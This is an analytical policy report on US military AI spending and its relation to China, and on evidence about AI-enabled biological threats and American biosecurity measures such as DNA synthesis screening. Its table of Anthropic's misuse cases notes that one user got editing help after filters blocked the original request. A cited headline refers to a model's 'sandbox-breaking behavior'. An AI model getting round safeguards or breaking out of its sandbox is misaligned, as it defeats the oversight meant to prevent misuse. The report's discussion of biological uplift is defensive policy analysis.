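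China's chip funds are better evidence that it is reacting to the United States. The government set up a national semiconductor fund of about 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of 204 billion in 2019, and a third of 344 billion (about $47 billion) in May 2024. The third came 19 months after Washington imposed broad chip controls, and its larger size is consistent with an effort to escape them. But China set up the first fund eight years before those controls, so it also had its own reasons to want a chip industry. The funds probably reflect both the constant term and the reaction term in Richardson's model.

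### What officials say the money is for

American officials give several reasons for the 2027 request, and the reasons vary with the item.

Officials mostly cite recent wars to justify spending on drones. The Pentagon's overview attributes the drone plan to "lessons learned from recent conflicts". Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helped present the budget, pointed to Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones cheaply and in large numbers, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). In testimony to the House in April, the Department of the Air Force (2026) described its request as an urgent response to shortfalls that the Iran war had exposed.

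The Pentagon's main argument for investing in AI infrastructure is about reducing waste. Its offices have bought separate clusters of AI chips as needed, and it wants to replace this approach with a shared system. It also promises an "enduring strategic advantage" but doesn't say over whom.

Officials mention China more when they discuss AI models and the total budget. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told senators in May that China was "the main adversary" and was copying American models by distillation. He said the United States had a lead of six to twelve months and might be able to extend it. In the same hearing, The Cipher Brief reports, he cited lessons from Iran when explaining why the rules on autonomous weapons needed to change. Trump told a defence forum in December that he wanted $1.5 trillion because "China and other countries are developing at an enormous pace",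 according to Fakti's *Trump calls for $1.5 trillion for the US military*.

At the same forum, Hegseth asked Congress to help American companies "leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril" (Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*). Since September the administration has called all AI "Super Intelligence", so he may not have been asking for money to build systems far more capable than humans.

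Senate appropriators cited both foreign adversaries and the problems that the year's fighting had exposed as reasons for the spending. They named China first, followed by Russia, Iran and North Korea, then described munitions shortages and slow purchasing.

Officials' stated reasons for spending are weak evidence of motive, since an official asking for money will use whatever argument might work. They are more informative when the official leaves out an obvious argument. China would have been an obvious justification for spending $53.6 billion on drones, but the Pentagon's budget staff cited wars in which American and Ukrainian forces had seen what drones could do.

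### What came first

The timing rules out some simple explanations for the spending. Trump announced the $1.5 trillion total on 7 January 2026, more than seven weeks before the war with Iran began, so the war can't have caused it. He said tariff revenue made the increase affordable. There was also no obvious Chinese advance in AI just before the announcement. DeepSeek had alarmed American investors a year earlier, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 three months after the Pentagon published its detailed request.

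The war could still have changed how the Pentagon divided the total, because the detailed request came out on 21 April. The separate package included $47 billion for munitions, many of which had been used up in the Iran campaign. But the armed forces normally spend more than a year preparing a budget, so the war more likely enlarged some requests than created them.

China was an important reason for starting the drone effort. When Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced Replicator, DAWG's predecessor, in August 2023, she said the United States needed large numbers of cheap autonomous systems to offset China's advantage in mass. Ukraine showed that cheap drones worked, and Iran made the need look more urgent. The rise from Replicator's budget to $53.6 billion is harder to attribute to China, because Chinese military plans did not change nearly as suddenly.

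The clearest American reaction to a particular Chinese move is a request for critical minerals funding, which is outside the AI part of the package. In April and October 2025, Beijing restricted exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and guided weapons. The Pentagon then requested $48.7 billion for critical minerals, including money for mines, processing and stockpiles. This was slightly more than it requested for AI infrastructure. The Pentagon's overview refers only to reliance on "foreign markets", but China dominates the processing of rare earths and was the only supplier that had just shown it was willing to cut the Pentagon off.

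Domestic politics also shaped the request. The largest section, $113.1 billion for the defence industrial base, included those minerals. The Pentagon presented it as support for Trump's revival of American industry, which he would want for electoral reasons with or without a foreign rival. Another $36 billion was for barracks, family housing and the school vouchers. Contractors and AI companies also had plenty to gain, and their lobbying probably helped some items, but no public record shows that it determined the size of the package.

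### What would remain without China

One way to combine this evidence is to imagine China as a friendly country with the same economy, and Russia, Iran and North Korea unchanged. The judgements below are rough, and the amounts are requests unless the table says otherwise.

| Item | Amount | Would it probably exist without China as a rival? |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and counter-drone weapons | $31.3 billion | Yes, though probably on a smaller scale |
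| Supply networks for autonomous systems | $13.5 billion | In part, since supplying forces under attack is hardest across the Pacific |
| AI infrastructure | $46.0 billion | In part, because the Pentagon needs compute for any enemy, but the scale is hard to explain |
| Munitions | $47.0 billion | Mostly, to replace what the Iran war used and to supply allies |
| Golden Dome missile defence | $17.5 billion | Mostly, because Russia and North Korea also have long-range missiles |
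| Critical minerals | $48.7 billion | Mostly not |
| Security partnerships with Taiwan and the Philippines | $1 billion, in the Senate draft | No |

Rivalry with China seems to explain much of the request, but less of the AI and autonomy money than the speeches suggest. It best explains the spending on minerals and Taiwan, and is only one of several reasons for the drone spending. Its role in the AI infrastructure spending is hardest to judge, because the Pentagon has published so little about why it needs $46 billion rather than, say, $10 billion. A planning document that calculated a shortfall in American military compute relative to China's would be strong evidence that this spending is a reaction to China. One that added up requests from American commands would suggest that the spending had more to do with demand inside the Pentagon.

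The exercise can't capture everything. Without China, American companies might have faced fewer export controls and the Pentagon might have started its AI programmes later. A friendlier China might also have sold the United States cheap drones, as it does to much of the world.

Officials' choices about what to protect when money runs short give another clue to their priorities. In June, Michael said that if the package failed, the Pentagon would consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to keep buying cheap autonomous ones. By December the White House was asking for exceptions in the next temporary funding bill, including for munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*. Pentagon officials have acknowledged that some priorities in the package may have to wait until fiscal 2028 (MeriTalk's *Hegseth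 Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* (2026)).

The administration put all $46 billion for AI infrastructure in the part of the budget that depended on a party-line vote, although it had a much better chance of getting at least some of the money through the ordinary budget. This was a strange choice for a government that believes a lead of a few months over China could be decisive, though it may have looked like a reasonable gamble after the success of 2025. In the ordinary budget for 2028, AI data centres would have to compete with ships and missiles for money, and the Pentagon would have to show how much it is willing to give up for them.

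## What is known about AI-enabled biological threats

None of the seven projects at the centre of the Pentagon's AI strategy is about biological weapons, which AI companies rank among the worst dangers of their products. Whether governments should give these weapons more attention depends on how much AI increases a threat that long predates it. The evidence so far comes from experiments, companies' own tests and reports of suspicious users, rather than attacks.

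AI could add to the threat in two ways. A general chatbot such as Claude or ChatGPT might help people with little training do work that normally takes an expert. A biological AI model, which learns mainly from data such as DNA or protein sequences rather than text, might help a skilled team design things it couldn't design before. Researchers use "uplift" to mean the ability a person gains from AI beyond what other tools, such as a search engine, would give them.

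### Individuals, groups and states

An individual usually lacks most of what a biological attack would require, so a chatbot's explanations could in theory help a great deal. But some individuals start with more. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Groups with money and trained members can still fail, as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did when it attempted biological attacks in the 1990s.

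A state weapons programme already has laboratories, staff and samples, so basic advice from AI adds little. It gains more from AI that can do the work of a rare specialist or reduce the number of failed designs. Its scientists can also recognise a model's mistakes and test its suggestions, which a novice can't. AI might therefore increase the number of individuals who could attempt an attack, while letting a state's programme work faster with fewer people. States have more reason than individuals to hold back from an attack, since an enemy can retaliate and an epidemic might reach their own population.

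American intelligence agencies think several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*. Anthropic adds its own claim that frontier models could speed up those programmes.

### What chatbots did for novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of whether chatbots help beginners in a real laboratory. The randomised trial included 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 76 of them worked with the internet alone, while 77 also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus that doesn't cause disease.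 Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

Four people with AI completed the core set (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without, overestimating both how easy the work was and how much AI would help.

The participants with AI did better on some measures. About 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62. They made this calculation after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

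With only nine successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. It had about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core set. Its null result is mildly reassuring, but it can't establish that chatbots gave no help.

The trial also can't show how much later models would help novices. Its participants mostly used models that are now well over a year old, and they had only four hours of training in using them. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people have become better at asking them for help. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a working laboratory and its materials, which a novice outside the trial would have to find. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

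*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger benefit on computer-based tests. Novices with chatbots got about 17% of the answers right, compared with 5% for novices who had only the internet. The paper reports a 4.16-fold improvement, but that is an odds ratio, and the percentage of correct answers rose a little over threefold. A chatbot can evidently help someone answer hard questions without helping them nearly as much with laboratory work. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial said they found YouTube the most useful resource, where they could watch somebody do the work.

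Neither study provides much evidence about people who already have laboratory skills. A bioengineering researcher writing in War on the Rocks estimates that tens of thousands of workers have the practical skills to recover a virus, though some viruses are far harder to recover than others. Someone with those skills but no knowledge of design might gain more from AI than an undergraduate would.

### Viruses designed by AI

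In the clearest advance by biological AI models, King, Driscoll and colleagues used a model called Evo to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria (*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, *Science*, August 2026). A genome is an organism's full set of genetic instructions, and one wrong letter can be enough to stop a virus from working. Earlier AI designs had involved only a few genes or other parts at a time.

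Evo produced about 700,000 candidates, all variations on a well-studied virus that infects the bacterium *E. coli*, according to The New York Times (2026). The researchers built 285 of them, and 16 worked. Some multiplied faster than the original. A mixture of the new viruses also overcame bacteria that had become resistant to the original, which a mixture of its natural relatives could not do. Doctors would like to use such viruses against infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

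None of the 16 viruses can infect people. The developers left viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and fungi out of Evo's training data, and they report that this prevents the basic model from designing human viruses. The designs were also fairly conservative. Only those at least 92% identical to a known virus worked, according to War on the Rocks. Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford, cautioned that the designs rely on the same biology as natural viruses.

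Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security were more worried about future developments. In a commentary published alongside the study and quoted by Common Dreams, they wrote that AI can now compose viral genomes but that "the governance to safely steer it" does not exist. Hanke praised the decision to leave out dangerous viruses, but nobody had required it or told the developers what to exclude, so another team could choose differently. Evo is also open source, so other people can train it further, and its developers can't guarantee that later versions will have the same limits.

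Hanke is also concerned that biosafety rules mostly depend on recognising a dangerous organism. Officials know that smallpox is dangerous, but they have no agreed way to judge a virus that has never existed. This problem would remain even if every laboratory followed the current rules.

The success rate of about 6% might not stay so low. War on the Rocks reports that in a related task, designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, the share of designs that worked rose from one in a thousand in 2022 to one in two in 2025. Whole viruses are much more complicated than single proteins, so the same improvement may take far longer or never come. In Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?*, Allison Berke of RAND says that nobody has a good sense of how quickly this ability is growing. Researchers also don't know whether a model must be trained on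 a particular dangerous virus before it can design one.

Biological AI models cost a fraction as much to develop as the latest Claude or GPT, so a country could be many months behind on frontier models and still have good biological ones. The threat from biological models therefore depends less on who builds the best frontier model, and slowing down the largest AI companies would do little to slow their development. The risks from frontier and biological models could also combine if AI agents become able to operate biological models for people who couldn't use them alone.

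### How developers rate their models

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. CB-1 therefore mostly concerns individuals and small groups, while CB-2 matters more for states and other well-funded teams.

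Anthropic placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 and below CB-2, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same rating "with some uncertainty", and in November it judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. OpenAI has used a similar category since July 2025, when it began treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology. It called this a precaution and said it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

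These ratings don't contradict the laboratory trial. They mostly concern newer models, and a company that can't rule out that a model is dangerous may assume it is.

Tests of Mythos 5.2 suggest that it saves experts a lot of time but doesn't give them good enough ideas. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results from an exercise in which teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult problem. Graders estimated that the same reports would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Yet no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also overestimated the originality of small changes to existing work.

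Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he doubts that this method would predict a sudden jump in ability. He also wants Anthropic to explain what score would have crossed the threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the evidence on Mythos 5.1, notes that Anthropic relies heavily on labor-intensive tests. Such tests are hard to repeat for every new model, and the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it has passed.

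Safeguards reduce the help that most users can get. Fable 5.2, the public version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks and passes them to an older model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Organisations can apply for fuller access, which requires vetting by Anthropic. A model's rating describes what it could do without these restrictions, so it overstates what an ordinary customer can do. It may better indicate what a thief could do with a stolen copy.

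### The users who hid their countries

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which users hid their locations while seeking Claude's help with research on pathogens or toxins. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the work "could support biological weapons development", but the company did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. It withheld the names of their countries and institutions.

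| Subject of the research | Reported link to a state | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| A mosquito-borne virus | Work planned at a military research institute | Editing, after filters had blocked the original request |
| Bird flu | None specified | Planning and data analysis, from older and weaker models |
| The virus family that includes smallpox | A state-associated laboratory | A full draft of a grant application in about an hour |
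| Animal venoms | A state-supported research programme | Help with a catalogue and design software, mainly for new medicines |
| Toxins | A national research programme | Computer-based design and progress reports |

Four of the five cases therefore have some reported connection to a state, but this falls far short of evidence of a state weapons programme. Governments pay for most basic research on infectious disease, and all five projects could have had peaceful uses. The smallpox-related proposal, for example, was about weakening a virus. The military institute is the most worrying detail, although armed forces also study diseases to protect their own troops.

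Hiding a location is weak evidence of bad intent. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in the countries concerned, so a cancer researcher there would also have to hide their location to use it. One user gave an instruction to keep descriptions of toxins and viral proteins vague in official reports. This is harder to explain innocently, but a scientist might do it to protect unpublished work.

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it called adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that state-linked scientists were using Claude for research with possible military uses, but did not conclude that an attack was imminent. Some coverage did not clearly distinguish what a model can do from what users have done with it. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the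 cases "provide evidence of capability", but the original passage from Anthropic described laboratory evaluations.

Andy Weber, a former Pentagon official responsible for biological defence, said in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop banned biological weapons, so the United States must deny their researchers access to the most capable models. His argument is based on his view of those governments, since Anthropic named none of them in connection with the possible efforts it said it had blocked.

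Outsiders can't check the disclosure, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in its main recommendation, which is to limit the most advanced biological capabilities to vetted users. But the company also published embarrassing facts about its own filters. They did little to impede the venom and toxin work because they were designed to stop novices from making known weapons, and they can't reliably distinguish a new medicine from a new poison.

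### How large the added risk is today

Alarmed and cautious researchers mostly accept the same experimental results but disagree about what is hardest in making a biological weapon. In 2025 Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey of RAND argued that AI models had already increased the danger, because people can put into words much of the practical knowledge that others think can't be written down. If Brent and McKelvey are right, a good enough chatbot could teach that knowledge. The failures in the laboratory trial count against their argument, but only for novices using the models available that summer. RAND researchers had found in 2024 that chatbots made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans, so the question is not settled even within RAND.

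Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center warn that weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. They also warn that overreaching rules could slow American progress in medicine and AI, and they consider that slowdown a national security risk in itself.

In *AI is designing viruses*, science writer Philip Ball argues that an attacker could usually do more damage with simpler methods than with an entirely new organism. That is a good reason not to treat the *Science* study as the arrival of a new weapon, but it is less reassuring about chatbots, which might help with the simpler methods. A War on the Rocks article criticises some biologists, including Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, for being too dismissive of the danger from AI-designed viruses, but it also rejects the idea that AI can invent a virus from nothing.

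The cautious reading fits the evidence on novices better. The evidence on skilled teams and states is much thinner, but it points towards a growing benefit from AI. Even a small relative increase in the chance of success could matter, because a successful attack might kill many people. If one attempt in 10,000 would succeed without AI, an uplift of 1.4 times would raise that to 1.4 in 10,000. This estimate leaves out people who would never have tried without AI.

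Several defences would be useful whichever side is right. Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace* lists outbreak surveillance and DNA synthesis screening, in which suppliers of made-to-order DNA check orders and customers for signs of danger. Screening is especially valuable because most other laboratory supplies have so many ordinary uses that an order reveals little. It needs regular updates, since Microsoft found in 2025 that some AI-designed toxic proteins could get past the checks. Software patches reduced that weakness, but screening is still voluntary for many suppliers.

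## Whether rivalry raises or crowds out attention to biological and other threats

Screening DNA orders would help against terrorists, careless researchers and foreign weapons programmes, so a government can support it regardless of competition with China. Rivalry could still affect how governments deal with such threats in three ways.

Rivalry with China could bring money and political support for countering biological and other threats. Preparing for epidemics usually competes for funds with hospitals and medical research, whereas Congress treats a Chinese threat as a defence matter, and defence has bigger budgets. Rivalry could also lead officials to block safeguards if they fear that a rule would slow American AI companies. Or it could divert attention from terrorism and disease, because officials who focus on Chinese companies have less time for anything else.

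If rivalry with China builds support for defences against attacks and outbreaks, officials should be citing China when they fund those defences. If it blocks safeguards, they should be citing China when they weaken or delay rules. If it diverts attention, measures against Chinese companies should be advancing while other measures on biological threats stall.

### Eight American measures

The table shows where the main American measures stood on 5 December 2026.

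| Measure | Threat | Is China a stated reason? | Force | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, April 2025 | Chinese dominance of biotechnology, and misuse | Yes, the main one | Advisory | Recommended at least $15 billion over five years |
| AI Action Plan's biosecurity measures, July 2025 | People using AI to make pathogens | Not for these measures | Recommendations, some now policy | No figure |
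| BIOSECURE Act, December 2025 | Dependence on Chinese companies, and their access to genetic data | Yes | Law, with bans likely from 2028 | Limits what agencies may buy |
| Cotton-Klobuchar bill, January 2026 | Dangerous DNA orders | Indirectly, through "American leadership" | Would bind all suppliers, but hasn't passed | None yet |
| Cybersecurity order, June 2026 | Hacking with AI | Trump cited it when he delayed the order | Voluntary for AI companies | No set amount |
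| High-risk research policy, July 2026 | Dangerous experiments on pathogens | Partly, as a place with poor oversight | Binding on federally funded research | Conditions on existing grants |
| Treasury investment rule, proposed October 2026 | Chinese military use of biotechnology | Yes | Would bind American investors | Limits private investment |
| DNA screening policy, November 2026 | Dangerous DNA orders | Not a main reason | Binding on federally funded researchers, fully from October 2027 | Depends on later funding |

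China is the reason for most of the measures on companies, investment and data, but it is much less prominent in those that would make pathogens harder to obtain.

The biotechnology commission, which Congress created, came closest to using China as a reason to spend. In its final report, it warned that China was close to dominating the field and that the United States had about three years to respond. Most of its proposals were industrial, but it also recommended DNA screening, as Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, points out. The commission's argument about China therefore also supported a safeguard that would work just as well against a terrorist.

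### Laws aimed at Chinese biotechnology

The BIOSECURE Act will stop federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern" and from hiring contractors that use those companies' products on federal work. The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) explains that the White House budget office must publish its first list of such companies by 18 December 2026. If agencies take all the time the law allows, the bans will begin in mid to late 2028, and some existing arrangements will be exempt until about 2033.

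Congress allowed this much time because American drug companies depend heavily on Chinese ones. In a 2024 survey of 124 biotechnology and drug companies, 79% had at least one contract or product with a Chinese contract manufacturer. The biotechnology commission reported that American firms would need at least eight years to replace WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that does research and manufacturing for them. The Pentagon added WuXi to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, then removed it in November to comply with a court order.

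Depending on a rival for medicines could be dangerous in an epidemic. In *Deterrence by Resilience*, a Harvard study, Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) urge the US government to find out how far the country relies on foreign suppliers for antibiotics, antivirals and their ingredients. They also argue that cuts to research agencies and universities are making the US less likely to win "the bio race". They use the race to argue for more public health research, as the unlocking theory predicts. But the BIOSECURE Act would not stop an American extremist from ordering pathogen DNA from an American supplier.

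The Treasury's proposal has even less to do with disease. Congress had told the Treasury to control American investment in five technologies, including AI and hypersonic weapons, and allowed it to add others. The National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes to Include Biotechnology as Prohibited Technology under COINS Act* reports that the Treasury has now proposed adding biotechnology. The proposed definition covers dangerous toxins and automated laboratories, but it also covers ordinary medicines and biofuels, and a ban on investing in Chinese biofuels might protect an American industry without preventing an epidemic.

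Congress has also moved faster on China than on DNA screening. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues list ten representative biosecurity bills from the 2023–2024 Congress, only two of which reached a floor vote in either chamber. One was an early version of the BIOSECURE Act, and the other would have required Senate approval for any pandemic agreement under the World Health Organization. None of the three bills devoted to DNA screening reached a floor vote. In the next Congress, the BIOSECURE Act became law as part of the annual defence authorization act, while the Cotton-Klobuchar bill had not had a committee vote by August 2026.

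This pattern fits the idea that rivalry diverts attention, but it could also reflect how much easier it is to limit what federal agencies buy than to regulate a whole industry. Purchasing limits also fit into the defence bill that Congress passes every year. The screening bills might have stalled even without concern about WuXi.

Some of the same politicians support both kinds of measure. Tom Cotton, a Republican and one of the Senate's harshest critics of China, introduced the screening bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Cotton said it would ensure "American leadership in biosecurity", according to The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the conservative think tank AEI, makes a similar appeal to national advantage in its title. Screening may win Republican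 votes more easily as a way to help American companies than as another regulation.

### The long wait for DNA screening

In April 2024, under President Biden's executive order on AI, the White House science office issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (OSTP, 2024). The framework presented screening as a way to manage the risks of AI while gaining its benefits for biology. Researchers with federal life sciences funding would have to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed it. From April 2025, suppliers would check orders of 200 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA. From October 2026, they would check orders as short as 50 nucleotides, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

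Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, and his administration described its new approach as removing barriers to American leadership in AI. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) explains that this put the status of the framework for screening DNA orders in doubt, because the framework came from the revoked order. The push to win the AI race therefore weakened a biological safeguard, though probably by accident, since screening DNA orders doesn't slow down AI training.

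In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the 2024 framework for nucleic acid synthesis screening within 90 days, but they took 18 months. In September 2026 ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's emergency preparedness agency, still carried instructions for researchers to wait for the new version.

The policy that appeared on 5 November is stronger than the one it replaced. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, explains how it will work in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Researchers with federal life sciences funding must buy DNA only from certified suppliers. The supplier must verify the customer and run every order of 50 nucleotides or more through screening software that NIST, the government's standards agency, has checked. The software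 reports flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI. Benchtop machines, which make DNA inside a laboratory, must not run any job that approved software hasn't authorised. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

But the policy doesn't cover researchers who take no federal money, and they do an estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens. 王 (2026) relays other criticisms in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a report for a Chinese science newspaper. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, worries that someone could split an order into short pieces and spread them among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that older benchtop machines remain in use and that people can alter pathogens without ordering DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considers the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but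 doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly.

Congress could close the largest gap by requiring every supplier to screen, as the Cotton-Klobuchar bill would. A similar House bill appeared on 31 August and went to a committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Both bills will expire when the current Congress ends in early January, and NTI is already asking for a combined version in the next one.

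American screening rules can also affect suppliers in other countries. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of the world market in synthetic DNA. They think an American law covering all sales could reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers. This influence depends on foreign companies being allowed to sell to Americans. BGI, a large Chinese DNA company, has promised to screen orders under an industry standard, but the Pentagon has listed it as a Chinese military company. If the BIOSECURE Act shuts such companies out of the American market, the United States will have less influence over how carefully they screen.

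### Staff cuts and their defenders

By the end of Biden's term, up to 30 people at the White House worked on biological security. After Trump returned, at times nobody there worked on it full-time, according to *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, an August 2026 Washington Post article republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. The article relies on anonymous former officials, who said the work had fallen to a changing group that included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and two CIA employees with little expertise in the subject.

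The administration also removed all the staff from the White House pandemic office, then revived it when Ebola spread in Africa in spring 2026. It closed a health security unit at the National Security Council and broke up biological threat teams at the Department of Homeland Security and the national intelligence office. The people who left each agency had been responsible for noticing threats that no single department handles.

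A White House official replied that the administration's commitment was "clear and ongoing", and that it was strengthening an inadequate and technically limited Biden-era policy. The official didn't answer questions about staffing. The November screening policy partly supports this defence, since it has checks and penalties that the earlier framework lacked. But the administration could have kept the old framework in force while it wrote a better one.

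The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* offers a more independent defence. It argues that governments have reorganised this work many times, and that moving pandemic planning into the National Security Council put it alongside the rest of biodefence, after separate offices had handled the two. But it agrees that the White House now has too few people. The think tank hosts a commission that campaigns for stronger biodefence, so its defence of part of the reorganisation carries some weight.

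Rivalry seems to explain little of this. The administration was cutting staff across the government, including in offices that dealt with foreign threats. An administration focused on Chinese biological weapons would have had good reason to keep its biodefence experts. The Washington Post also reports that Trump's team concentrated on removing barriers to AI in its first year, which may help explain why officials were in no hurry to replace the safeguards they had inherited. But the former officials the newspaper quotes describe a shortage of expertise, not an order to avoid slowing AI.

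Resentment of China more clearly helped to justify America's withdrawal from the World Health Organization. In the January 2025 order announcing it, Trump criticised the organisation's handling of COVID-19 and complained that China paid far less than the United States did. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues say the United States now lacks adequate arrangements to detect new threats as early as it could through the organisation.

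### Biodefence money from 2024 to 2027

The federal government publishes no single biodefence budget, because the work includes vaccine research, disease monitoring, laboratory security and military medicine. Leader's Edge (2025), a magazine for insurance brokers, reports that the federal organisations involved had more than $20 billion in 2024. Many of them also do other work, so this figure is a rough upper limit on biodefence spending.

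An analysis by the Council on Strategic Risks, a Washington think tank, found that biodefence spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and fell slightly in 2025, the first year of Trump's second term. For 2026, the administration proposed much larger cuts to health agencies, but Congress rejected them (Faust, 2026, *The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again*). By October, Congress seemed likely to reject the cuts proposed for 2027 too.

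For 2027, the administration requested $3.3 billion for ASPR, the emergency preparedness agency, according to the agency's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*. That is $355 million, or about 10%, less than Congress provided for 2026. In the same budget, the Pentagon requested $46 billion for AI infrastructure, nearly 14 times the request for all of ASPR.

This comparison reveals a lot about the administration's priorities, but it doesn't show that money was moved from biodefence to military AI. Different congressional committees handle the two budgets, and neither the cut nor the increase had become law by early December. ASPR's $355 million would have paid for less than 1% of the AI plan.

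Health agencies think they need far more money than they are getting. ASPR (2026) published a spending plan for medical defences from 2025 to 2029, based on what agencies say they need, not what the president requested. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump to prepare* quotes Prashant Yadav of the Council on Foreign Relations, who says agencies with overlapping responsibilities have not set clear priorities. Nobody has decided what to fund first if Congress provides only part of the money.

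Officials' stated reasons for cutting back have little to do with China. Managers at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases told staff to remove "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. A spokesperson said the institute was sharpening its focus on Americans' most pressing health problems today, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. Anthony Fauci, who ran the institute for 38 years, became a target for Republicans during COVID-19. Anger about that pandemic is a more likely reason for neglecting pandemic preparedness than rivalry with China.

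The Pentagon has been more willing to pay for biodefence. A former leader of Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's programme to produce a COVID-19 vaccine quickly, is working there on using AI to develop new defences. The project includes analysing billions of small changes to antibodies to respond to new forms of the virus and deter biological warfare. This is some evidence that the same science attracts support more easily as a military project, although no separate budget for the project is public.

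### Why cyber moved faster

The government responded much more quickly to AI that can hack. Mythos and similar models alarmed officials in spring 2026, and Trump signed the cybersecurity order on 2 June. According to the National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), the order requires the NSA and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency, to develop a classified test to identify models with advanced hacking skills. Besides the voluntary 30-day review, the government asks the developers of such models to help choose which operators of power grids and other essential services should get early access.

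The order also directs agencies to strengthen their own networks and to help rural hospitals, small banks and local utilities defend theirs. The Treasury must set up a voluntary clearing house where companies can coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes. Prosecutors must give priority to crimes committed with AI. But the order forbids compulsory licensing of models, and it sets aside no specific sum, though it directs the budget office to check whether money is available for grants.

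A model's hacking skills are easier to demonstrate than its biological ones. A tester can give a model a copy of a real network and see within hours whether it gets in. Researchers can't responsibly test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon by letting them make one, so they have to rely on written tests and work with harmless organisms. Officials can therefore always ask for more evidence of a biological threat, but it is hard for them to doubt a hacking threat when a model has just found flaws in a classified system.

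The government was also better organised for cyber than for biosecurity. The NSA and CISA already had the staff and authority to test software, whereas no federal agency is responsible for biosecurity as a whole. The NSA could also use these models in its own operations, so early access offered it more than a warning of threats. Early access to a model's advice on pathogens offers no agency a comparable benefit, since the United States doesn't have an offensive biological weapons programme.

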